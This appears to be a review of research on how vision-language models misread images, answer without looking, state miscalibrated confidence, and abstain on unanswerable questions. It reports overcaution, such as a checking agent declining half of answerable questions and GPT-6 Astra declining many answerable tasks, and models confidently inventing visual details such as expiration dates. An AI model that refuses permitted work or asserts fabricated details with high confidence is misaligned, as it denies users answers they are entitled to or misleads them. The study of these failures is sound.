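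Suppose someone asks on 15 March whether their milk is still in date, and the stamp on the carton reads 12 March. A model that misreads the stamp as 17 March works out that two days remain and answers "yes". Its date arithmetic is right, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. Another model answers "yes" because most milk in people's kitchens is in date. It would give the same answer for a photograph of any carton, so a sharper photograph might correct the first model but not this one.

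### Sound reasoning from a misread image

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand, most of them to questions about mathematics and diagrams. Among the wrong answers with confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was visual details that the model had invented or misperceived. Flawed logical shortcuts and prior assumptions that overrode the image each caused fewer errors. A cut-off of 0.40 is low, so a cautious threshold would reject some of these answers. But in a separate check of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, confidence in the visual description was high whether or not the model had read the image correctly.

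Perception also accounts for many errors in the newest models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what an image or short video implies, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models by their main cause. Misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, caused 53%. Missing or misreading something the scene only implied caused 41%, and faulty reasoning from correct facts caused 5%. The model failed to commit to an answer in only 51 cases, or 0.6%.

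These shares are approximate. Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes using only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, so it could have mistaken some reasoning errors for visual ones. The benchmark also excludes questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, which makes reasoning errors less likely.

Models can fix some of these mistakes by looking at the image again. When Guo and colleagues ran four models inside agent software that let them inspect images repeatedly, the models' combined failures on 387 tasks fell from 944 to 759. But zooming in on a flat image does not recover depth, and errors in which a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be aligned in depth hardly changed, going from 102 to 101.

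Extra checking can also fail because the model measures the wrong part of the image. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, includes a question about the molecular weight of a faint protein spot labelled "22". Grok 4.7 spent 27 turns on it, viewed 20 images and drew grids and reference lines, but answered 50–70 kilodaltons when the correct range was 40–50. It appears to have measured the printed label and its arrow, which sit slightly higher than the spot. A user who took this effort as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the wrong answer.

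### A separate confidence score for perception

A single confidence score can't show whether a model is unsure of what is in the picture or of what follows from it. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained models to describe the image first and reason second, and to state a confidence for each part. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

c = 2 · c_visual · c_reasoning / (c_visual + c_reasoning).

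If the model assigns a confidence of 0.2 to its reading of the date stamp and 1.0 to its arithmetic, the overall confidence is the harmonic mean, 0.33. An ordinary average would give 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so high confidence in the reasoning can't make up for low confidence in the reading.

Training the visual score requires some way to tell whether each description is reliable, and the training data had no labels for that. Xiao and colleagues used two measurements as a substitute. They covered a random 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the description's tokens changed, a quantity called the KL divergence, D. If the probabilities barely move, the description did not depend much on the picture. They also measured the average token entropy H, which is high when the model wavers between different words. Apart from a small constant that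 prevents division by zero, the visual certainty is

S = ln D − ln H.

This measure separated correct from incorrect image descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, on 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers, for overall confidence that matched correctness, and for visual confidence that matched S after rescaling. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-4B over 13 benchmarks.

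| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Two scores, no visual certainty signal | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Two scores with the visual certainty signal | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The full method also penalizes visually uncertain words more heavily when the answer is wrong. Asking for two scores did not help by itself. Adding either of the visual measurements to training improved the ranking, raising the AUROC to 0.72, and adding both raised it to 0.75. Xiao and colleagues did not report coverage at a fixed risk, so it is unclear how many of the most confident errors the method removes.

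A follow-up study, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on what the trained scores measure. The researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and compared the confidence scores. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82% to 90% for the version trained by Xiao and colleagues. Blocking access to all of the model's written reasoning raised confidence slightly.

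Yang and colleagues also found phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in 57.2% of the trained model's responses, but confidence did not systematically fall after them.

The image remained available in these tests, so a model could estimate how hard a question is from the image and the question, and rank answers fairly well across a benchmark, without using its own description. That would explain how AUROC could improve while confidence became less sensitive to the description. But a confidence score based on apparent difficulty would miss misreadings on questions that look easy, and those errors matter most at a 1% risk limit.

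### High scores without the images

Removing the image is the easiest way to study the second cause. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images and did not tell them the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. In other tests without images, models described details that did not exist, including expiration dates.

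Part of that accuracy comes from guessing among the listed options. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper gives enough figures to compare the results with chance. Each cell shows accuracy with the images, then without them.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 76.0%, 47.9% | 68.0%, 49.6% | 81.0%, 44.6% |
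| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 65.5%, 43.9% | 65.9%, 49.2% | 77.8%, 37.9% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 61.5%, 43.8% | 63.5%, 44.9% | 68.8%, 32.1% |

All nine results without images are well above chance. But the models kept an average of 63% of their accuracy without images, less than the paper's overall figure, and Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half. Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images always exceeded the amount the images added. By these figures, though, images added more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the medical and microscopy questions than it scored without them.

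GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt told it the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Benchmark designers often use prompts like this to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss some of them.

A model that does well without a picture may still use the picture when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But their attempt to clean the benchmarks gives some indirect evidence that a model can ignore the picture. They removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image. On the 240 microscopy questions that remained, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% correctly with the images, which is below chance.

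The cleaning explains part of that drop, because it keeps only questions that the models answered wrongly from the text alone. A model that gave the same answers with the image as without it would get all of them wrong. GPT-5.1's below-chance result therefore suggests that the wording still led it towards wrong options when it had the image, although the remaining questions may also be harder.

A model can score high on an image benchmark by learning patterns in the questions and answers, even if it cannot read the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average, though it had the advantage of training on the same benchmark.

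Other benchmarks depend much more on their images. On the Korean exam questions of *KMMMU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images. The questions that another model, GPT-5 Mini, still answered often had most of the decisive facts in their text, or had options that general knowledge could rule out. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, where answers are open-ended, GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It had instructions in that test not to guess if it lacked information, so 6.6% may understate the score it could have reached by guessing.

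A model can also rely on common knowledge even when it has the image. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VTK-Bench*, give the example of a model that reports four propellers on a drone with eight. It may have miscounted, followed a false statement in the prompt, or assumed four because that is typical for a drone. They built 300 test cases in which the image, the prompt and common knowledge each supported a different answer, and tested 11 open models on them. In most of the models, common knowledge caused more errors than false statements did. Larger models in the Qwen3-VL series followed false statements much less often, but their reliance on common knowledge did not fall steadily with size.

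For some tasks that seem purely visual, the answers can be partly predicted from text. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested models on estimating the real size of objects from single photographs. On one of its two image sets, no open model that was given the photograph did better than ChatGPT 5.5 did without it.

### What happens to confidence when the image is removed

If confidence came from the picture, it should collapse when the picture is gone. Xiao and colleagues tested this on DynaMath, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams:

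| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Confidence with image | Confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Trained with one confidence score | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The original model answered 48.6% of these questions correctly with the diagrams. Without them, its average confidence was 0.70, which is higher than its accuracy with the diagrams would justify.

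A model's confidence can rise when the image is blank or missing. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma had an average confidence of 57 in its chosen answer with the real mammogram. With a blank image or none, that average rose to 95, while its confidence in the correct answer fell to 10 or less.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) replaced each image with a written description of it. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small, older model, fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence stayed at about 97% despite the 16-point loss of accuracy. Adding a new picture generated from the description raised accuracy to 84.4% and lowered the calibration error to 0.149, so lost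 information explains only part of the problem.

In one test of simple questions, however, the model's probabilities did reflect the loss of the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used 149 questions about whether an object was present, all with the correct answer "yes". When the image was removed, the probability of "yes" fell close to that of "no".

A selector can learn from the same comparison. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, trained a small network to predict from a model's internal state, before it begins to answer, whether the answer will be correct. During training, the network also scored the internal state that the same question produced with a black image. For each correct answer, a penalty applied unless the score with the real image exceeded the score with the black one by a margin γ:

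penalty = max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black)).

The black image is needed only in training, so the selector adds very little work when the model is in use. Across 30,514 questions and five open-weight models, the selector's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.75 without the penalty and 0.66 when the researchers prompted the models to state their certainty. Nearly all the stated certainties were above 0.8, whether the answer was right or wrong.

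Even so, 8.7% of the answers that the new selector scored at 0.8 or higher were wrong. Like Whitehead and colleagues' selector, it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Strong models still make visual errors on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts, some with images and some with text only, in 136 families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

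The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then ran each prompt four times and counted a family of four questions as passed only if every answer was correct. By that measure, the five models passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

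To pass a family, a model must give 16 correct answers in a row. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The actual pass rate is 85.8%, so the errors must cluster in certain families. A failed family contains between three and four wrong answers out of 16 on average.

That average could describe a model that always gets one of the four questions wrong, or one that occasionally gets each of them wrong. Asking each question repeatedly would reveal the occasional errors, because the answers would differ, but it might not reveal the consistent one.

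Kelly and colleagues began each family of prompts with a question that at least one of five named models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Because of this selection, the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, and the 73% share partly reflects which kinds of failure the researchers collected.

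### The same wrong answer every time

A model can be consistent without being able to detect its own errors. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The second has a 10% chance of error on every try, and its wrong answers to any one question are all the same. Each model answers every question four times, and the system replies only if all four answers agree.

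| | Repeats its errors | Errs at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Questions answered correctly all four times | 90% | 66% |
| Coverage when all four must agree | 100% | 66% |
| Risk on those answers | 10% | 0.02% |

A consistency test ranks the first model higher. But keeping only consistent answers removes none of its errors and almost all of the second model's, so only the second could meet a 1% risk limit this way. Semantic entropy and other scores based on repeated sampling have the same weakness.

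Artificial Analysis ran each of its 161 tasks on scientific images three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved 45% all three times, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. GPT-6 Astra is clearly more dependable, but both models failed about a quarter of the tasks on every run. Comparing the runs could reveal those failures only if the wrong answers differed.

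Models from different companies sometimes give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows six questions on which GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. One asks whether the chains between a team of horses and a plough are under load. The chains are taut, but all nine answers described them as slack. Another asks which way the wind is blowing, judging by a striped flag. All nine answers were "from right to left", but the wind is blowing towards the camera. Checking whether the answers agreed, across attempts or across models, would not have revealed these errors.

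Elorian, which helped build the benchmark, chose these examples for display, so they don't show how common such agreement is. The paper has broader evidence that models share weaknesses. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Models that fail for the same reason may still give different wrong answers, but the shared weakness makes a second model a less independent check.

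People also found it hard to tell which of their answers were wrong. The 20 annotators who took the test marked each answer as sure or unsure. They were right on 94.1% of the 459 questions they were sure about and on 85.7% of the other 63. This gives an AUROC of only about 0.57, which is a rough estimate because there were only 36 errors and two levels of confidence. Withholding every unsure answer would have lowered their error rate from 6.9% to 5.9%.

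## Do models decline questions that the image cannot answer?

If a thumb covers the date on a milk carton in a photograph, a model cannot read the date and should abstain. Leading models from 2025 almost never abstained in such cases unless the prompt mentioned that they could. Researchers have since found several ways to make models abstain more, but some of these methods also cause models to give many fewer correct answers.

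### How researchers obtain unanswerable questions

In VizWiz, 28.63% of the questions are unanswerable or come with an unsuitable image, because the blind users who asked them could not check their own photographs. These questions are realistic, but they don't show how a model would have answered them with a better picture.

Many newer benchmarks start from an answerable question and make it unanswerable. For the milk carton, someone could cover or blur the date, add a caption with a different date, or ask when the owner opened the carton. In a multiple-choice question, removing the correct date from the options is enough. The benchmark MM-UPD removes correct answers in this way, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. It also pairs questions with options that do not fit them, or with unrelated images.

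Such changes can leave traces that reveal which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, trained small classifiers to identify unanswerable questions from the text alone or the image alone. The text-only classifier was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD. The image-only classifier was right more than 99% of the time on a part of TUBench that blanks out table cells. Text cues are legitimate when the answer options don't fit the question, because that mismatch is in the text. For other kinds of unanswerable question, a model could score well without comparing the question with the image.

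### How MM-AQA alters its questions

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built MM-AQA, a set of 2,079 questions, from two existing benchmarks. MMMU, a college-level exam benchmark, supplied 553 questions, of which 253 are unanswerable. MMLongBench-Doc, which tests the reading of long documents, supplied 1,526, of which 689 are unanswerable.

There are 22 kinds of alteration. A program first estimates where the necessary information is, so that the alteration damages it. If an MMMU question depends on its picture, the program may cover at least 70% of the picture with black rectangles, cut away half of it, blur it or darken it. Otherwise a language model rewrites the question. For example, one rewritten engineering question allows two calculation conventions that give different answers.

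For documents, the program may hide half of the pages that contain the evidence and crop the rest, erase or change numbers, or merge table columns. It may also append a note that contradicts the document, or change the question to ask about a year the document does not cover.

Two vision-language models then judged whether each altered question was answerable. The benchmark kept a question if both judged it unanswerable, and people decided whether to keep it if the models disagreed. This process discarded 12% of the MMMU questions and 17% of the document questions. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 200 questions from each part and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable ones.

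Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the checking models came from the same families as the tested ones. This overlap probably makes the tested models look better at abstaining, because the check tends to select questions that such models can recognise as unanswerable when asked.

### What a stricter prompt and a checking agent change

The standard prompt asks for a direct answer and does not mention abstaining. The stricter prompt warns that mistakes could send the user to prison and tells the model to reply "I Don't Know" if it is unsure. Because the stricter prompt changes both the stated consequence of an error and the permission to abstain, the results can't show the effect of each change separately.

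In a third set-up, a second agent checks the model's answer and either approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". The table covers the MMMU part. The third and last columns are calculated from the published rates. In the last column, any answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error.

| Model and set-up | Correct on answerable | Declined, answerable | Declined, unanswerable | Errors among answers given |
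|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3% | 1% | 4.9% | 62% |
| GPT-5, stricter prompt | 61.8% | 11% | 37.2% | 56% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt with checker | 53.6% | 22% | 61.7% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7% | 0% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stricter prompt | 59.7% | 5% | 41.7% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt with checker | 38.2% | 50% | 82.9% | 41% |

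With the stricter prompt, Claude declined far more of the unanswerable questions but still answered more than half of them. Its accuracy on the other questions fell by only one point.

The checker caught most of those but also declined half of the answerable questions. Some of these refusals prevented wrong answers. On the 300 answerable questions, Claude alone gave about 182 right and 118 wrong answers, while Claude with the checker gave about 115 right and 36 wrong. The checker is instructed to reject wrong answers as well as unsupported ones, and a user might want it to abstain in both cases. The benchmark counts every refusal of an answerable question as a failure, even one that prevented an error. Allowing up to three rounds of revision did not help Claude. It then got 39.3% of the answerable questions right and declined 77.8% of the unanswerable ones.

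The stricter prompt worked better on documents. Claude's refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 17.0% to 71.2%, while its correct answers fell from 67.3% to 64.6%. GPT-5's refusals rose from 2.0% to 53.5%, and its correct answers fell from 62.9% to 61.2%.

A less threatening instruction, to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding, did better still on the MMMU part. Claude answered 64.3% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On documents, however, the same instruction cut correct answers to 46.4% and raised refusals to 82.8%.

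### Why one rate is not enough

A program that always replies "I don't know" would give the desired response to 46% of all questions in the MMMU part, because it declines every unanswerable one. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 gives the desired response to 39% and Claude to about a third. On a single combined score, the program would therefore rank above both models, even though it never answers a question.

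The combined score also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If their share is u, it equals

score = (1 − u) · correct on answerable + u · declined on unanswerable.

The checker raises Claude's score only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. It would help at the VizWiz share of 28.63%, but if only 5% of questions were unanswerable, it would lower the score from 57.7% to 40.4%. Someone who knows both rates can redo this calculation for their own users.

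The two rates can also show whether a method abstains selectively or merely more often. Suppose a model gets a share a of the answerable questions right and declines a share d of the unanswerable ones. If it then withholds a random share p of its answers, the rates become

correct = a · (1 − p)

declined = d + (1 − d) · p.

Random refusals that brought Claude to 41.7% on unanswerable questions would leave it with 36% correct, compared with 59.7% under the stricter prompt. Random refusals that matched the checker's result on unanswerable questions would leave 10% correct, compared with 38.2% with the checker. Both methods are therefore much better than chance at selecting which questions to refuse, although the checker loses more correct answers.

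Sampling ten answers and abstaining when none had a majority worked no better than declining at random. With this method, Claude got 49.0% correct and declined 17.3%, while random refusals at the same rate would have left about 51% correct.

### Which gaps Claude noticed

Madhusudhan and colleagues broke down Claude's refusals by type of alteration, using the stricter prompt and step-by-step reasoning:

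| Source | Alteration | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Question asks for something the image cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Question allows conflicting answers | 48 | 45.8% |
| MMMU | Image blurred, darkened or behind bars | 60 | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Image masked or cropped | 80 | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden | 354 | 86.4% |
| Documents | Evidence corrupted | 196 | 71.4% |
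| Documents | Question outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 85 | 37.6% |

The paper concludes that models abstain when information is obviously missing but try to infer an answer when some evidence remains. The masked images are most like a photo with a thumb over the date stamp, and Claude declined only about a quarter of the questions about them.

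Some of the labels are debatable. A contradictory note leaves the original document intact, so a reader could reasonably trust the document over the note. A changed number may look like any other number on the page. A model that answers in these cases has not always missed something.

Nobody measured how well people do on MM-AQA. The paper's estimate for experts assumes that they never decline an answerable question and decline 98.5% of unanswerable ones, so the gap between models and people is uncertain. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also no longer their developers' strongest models.

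### Models can often spot the gap when asked

A study by He and Chen tested whether models fail to notice missing evidence or notice it and answer anyway. Their benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. A model wrote the questions, and the researchers removed those whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. A manual audit of 100 test questions found 93% of the annotations correct.

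The test used two prompts. One contained only the image and the question, and the other also asked whether the image was enough to answer the question.

| Models | Prompt | Accepted, answerable | Declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | Question only | 100.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 open models | "Is it answerable?" | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 3 closed models | Question only | 98.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 closed models | "Is it answerable?" | 68.4% | 94.9% |

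The models could usually identify the unanswerable questions when asked directly. But the closed models also rejected almost a third of the answerable ones, so using this check as a filter would leave many answerable questions unanswered.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, had information about whether a question could be answered from the image, even when it was not asked to judge this. A simple score computed from its internal state before it answered separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering so strongly that this information rarely affects the reply. When they trained the model to choose between answering and abstaining before writing anything else, the share of correct choices rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, which probably made the task easier.

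### Two benchmarks with different blind spots

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 unanswerable questions about photographs and AI-generated pictures. Four models wrote the questions, and at least three of them were also tested. Some questions, such as why elephants have gathered by the water, need context from outside the image. Others rest on a false premise, ask for a subjective judgement, or refer vaguely to "the thing".

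On average, the models refused 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B refused the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B, a model of similar size, refused the fewest, at 7.4%. The benchmark has no answerable questions, so these rates don't show whether Llama is better at identifying unanswerable questions or refuses more often whether or not a question can be answered.

The question selection also lowers the average, because Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it. Those five models are among the 28. Subjective questions form the largest group, and models rarely refused them, though a thoughtful reply about the mood of a picture may serve a user better than a refusal.

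Further training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on MoHoBench from 28.9% to 98.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary MMMU questions fell only from 50.9% to 49.8%. The model evidently did not refuse everything, but it may have learned to recognise the style of MoHoBench questions, which look very different from MMMU's exam questions. The average rating of its reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. In another experiment, a different training method raised refusals to 99.9% but reduced MMMU accuracy to 17.0%.

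*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) includes questions that models should answer. Each of its 255 basic questions comes with a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced none, some or all of these three with material about something else, which gave 4,080 test items across real and AI-generated media. Every question lets the model abstain. The table shows how often three of the ten models abstained on the items with AI-generated media, and how often human annotators judged that they should.

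| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5% | 18.2% | 43.8% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 59.6% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

Gemini 2.0 would look best if the benchmark tested only the last column, but it also abstained on 43.8% of the items with two replacements. Step-by-step reasoning mainly made it answer more often, lowering its abstention rate to 24.2% on those items and to 50.8% on items with all three sources replaced. Gemini 2.5's average confidence was still 96.9% when all three sources were wrong.

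There is reason to doubt that models abstain too often when two of the inputs are replaced. The annotators chose the option with the most support, even if the video, sound and text showed three different things. A careful person who noticed the conflict might prefer to abstain.

### Do the repair methods abstain selectively?

Two methods from November 2026 add abstention to an existing model without retraining it. Zhang's ReFrain starts with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B already trained to answer MM-UPD's multiple-choice questions. A linear classifier, or probe, uses the model's scores for the first token of its reply to compute an answerability score. If this score is below a threshold, the program replaces the model's answer with the "none of the above" option.

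The threshold comes from a limit on lost correct answers:

loss(τ) = share of answerable questions that the model got right and that have s(x) < τ.

ReFrain uses a separate set of questions to pick the highest threshold that keeps this loss within a set limit, such as 0.5%. It can only withhold answers, so it never changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

On the test set, the 0.5% budget raised correct abstention from 54.6% to 74.1% and lost 8 correct answers among 5,626 answerable questions. With a budget of zero, correct abstention reached 61.9% and no correct answers were lost. The same probe with its usual threshold reached 92.2% but lost 298 correct answers. ReFrain therefore loses few correct answers in large part because of the choice of threshold.

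Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, instead change the model's internal activity before it answers. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. They find features that are active when the model correctly abstains and others that are active when it correctly answers. Dr. No then strengthens the first group and weakens the second:

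new activity = old activity + g(x) · α · (v_abstain − v_answer).

Here v_abstain and v_answer are the combined directions of the two groups, and α sets the strength of the change. The factor g(x), between 0 and 1, makes the change larger when features linked to abstention are already active.

The next table compares both methods with alternatives. UNK-VQA is a benchmark of altered questions about images. For this benchmark, Dr. No used LLaVA-1.6, an older model with 7 billion parameters. The last column shows how many correct answers would remain if random refusals had produced the same rate of correct abstention.

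| Benchmark and method | Correct, before and after | Correct abstention, before and after | Correct with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, ReFrain at 0.5% | 87.2%, 87.1% | 54.6%, 74.1% | 50% |
| MM-UPD, same probe, usual threshold | 87.2%, 81.9% | 54.6%, 92.2% | 15% |
| MM-UPD, ordinary refusal training | 87.2%, 85.3% | 54.6%, 87.5% | 24% |
| UNK-VQA, Dr. No | 37.5%, 31.5% | 33.2%, 50.3% | 28% |
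| UNK-VQA, entropy threshold | 37.5%, 29.0% | 33.2%, 49.8% | 28% |
| UNK-VQA, abstention prompt | 37.5%, 6.1% | 33.2%, 93.8% | 3% |

ReFrain is clearly selective on this benchmark. On UNK-VQA, Dr. No does only a little better than refusing at random, so most of its gain comes from abstaining more often. The entropy threshold is barely better than chance.

Dr. No was more selective on MM-UPD. When the options did not fit the question, correct abstention rose from 65.3% to 77.4%, while correct answers fell by less than a percentage point. Abstention rose less, from 32.3% to 40.9%, when only the correct option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that their features mainly detect mismatches, whereas noticing a missing option requires checking each choice.

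ReFrain's results also depend on the benchmark. Its probe was trained on MM-UPD questions, whose text often reveals whether they are answerable, and "none of the above" was always an option. The probe still transferred to a new set of science diagrams with the same three types of alteration. On these, it raised correct abstention from 21.7% to 66.1% at the 0.5% setting without losing any of 836 correct answers.

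A score that detects wrong answers well may be worse at detecting unanswerable questions. Zhang adapted Khanmohammadi and colleagues' selector, which compares the real image with a black one, and ran it with the same 0.5% budget. The adapted version predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.90, but correct abstention reached only 58.2%.

### Newer models

Recent models can recognise missing evidence, but whether they do can depend on how the remaining data is presented. *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* (2026) removed the part of a spectrum that contained the answer and presented the rest as tables or plots. A model listed as Luna, set to low reasoning effort, abstained on all the tables that gave wavelengths in nanometres, but on none of the tables that used electronvolts and at most 19% of the plots. Each format had only 16 test cases.

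*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that analyse decades of satellite data with software tools. Twelve of the 238 questions cover periods with too few clear observations to support a conclusion. Each model attempted every question three times, so it had 36 runs on those twelve questions. Another 73 questions ask what is on the ground or what happened there, and have enough data to answer them. The accuracy column covers all 226 answerable questions.

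| Model | Accuracy | Declined, insufficient evidence | Declined, answerable questions about the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88.6% | 35 of 36 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 5 of 36 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.7% | 20 of 36 | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined almost all the questions that lacked evidence and few of the others. These rates cannot be compared with those on MM-AQA, because every question accepted "insufficient evidence" as an answer and an agent could count the usable observations. Twelve questions are also too few to separate models with similar results.

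GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Flash had nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini almost never abstained, even without evidence. Astra always abstained when evidence was lacking, but it also declined to answer in more than a third of its runs on answerable questions about the ground. It often stopped after a few steps, mostly without viewing an image. Claude Opus 5.5 was correct on all three attempts for nearly half of the questions that Astra declined every time.

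## Does a confidence threshold still work on new kinds of input?

A published C@1, the coverage at 1% risk, is calculated with the threshold that worked best on the test questions, but a developer has to choose a threshold before users ask any questions. In tests so far, when thresholds were chosen in advance, error rates stayed close to the target on familiar questions but often exceeded it on harder ones.

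### When the same score means different things

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues measured the problem on text-only questions. They trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as news or trivia. When the model's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A threshold accepts or rejects both groups of answers together because it depends only on that probability.

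Suppose a developer sets a threshold that gives 1% risk on familiar questions. If a share v of the answers the system gives are to unfamiliar questions, the overall risk is

risk = (1 − v) · risk on familiar answers + v · risk on unfamiliar answers.

If 10% of the unfamiliar answers above the threshold are wrong and v is 10%, the overall risk is 1.9%, almost double the limit. If the confidence scores drop on unfamiliar questions, fewer of those answers pass the threshold, so the system answers fewer questions but its risk may stay close to 1%.

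A published C@1 can hide this failure. To compute it on the mixed questions, a researcher raises the threshold until the risk is back at 1%, then reports only the lower coverage. The threshold in the developer's system doesn't change, so users get the extra errors.

Mixing the questions also makes the ranking worse, so coverage falls even with the best threshold. At 20% risk, Kamath and colleagues' model could answer 48.2% of the mixed questions using its own probabilities. A small selector trained only on SQuAD raised this to 53.7%, and adding questions from a third dataset to its training raised it to 56.1%. A perfect ranking would have given 74.9%. Some of the confident errors were marking errors. In a sample from one pair of datasets, 62% were valid alternative answers or quoted a slightly different stretch of text.

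### Learning from your peers

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, ran the same kind of test on images. They took familiar questions from VQA v2 and unfamiliar ones from the adversarial benchmark AdVQA. Both datasets take their photographs from the same source, so mainly the questions change.

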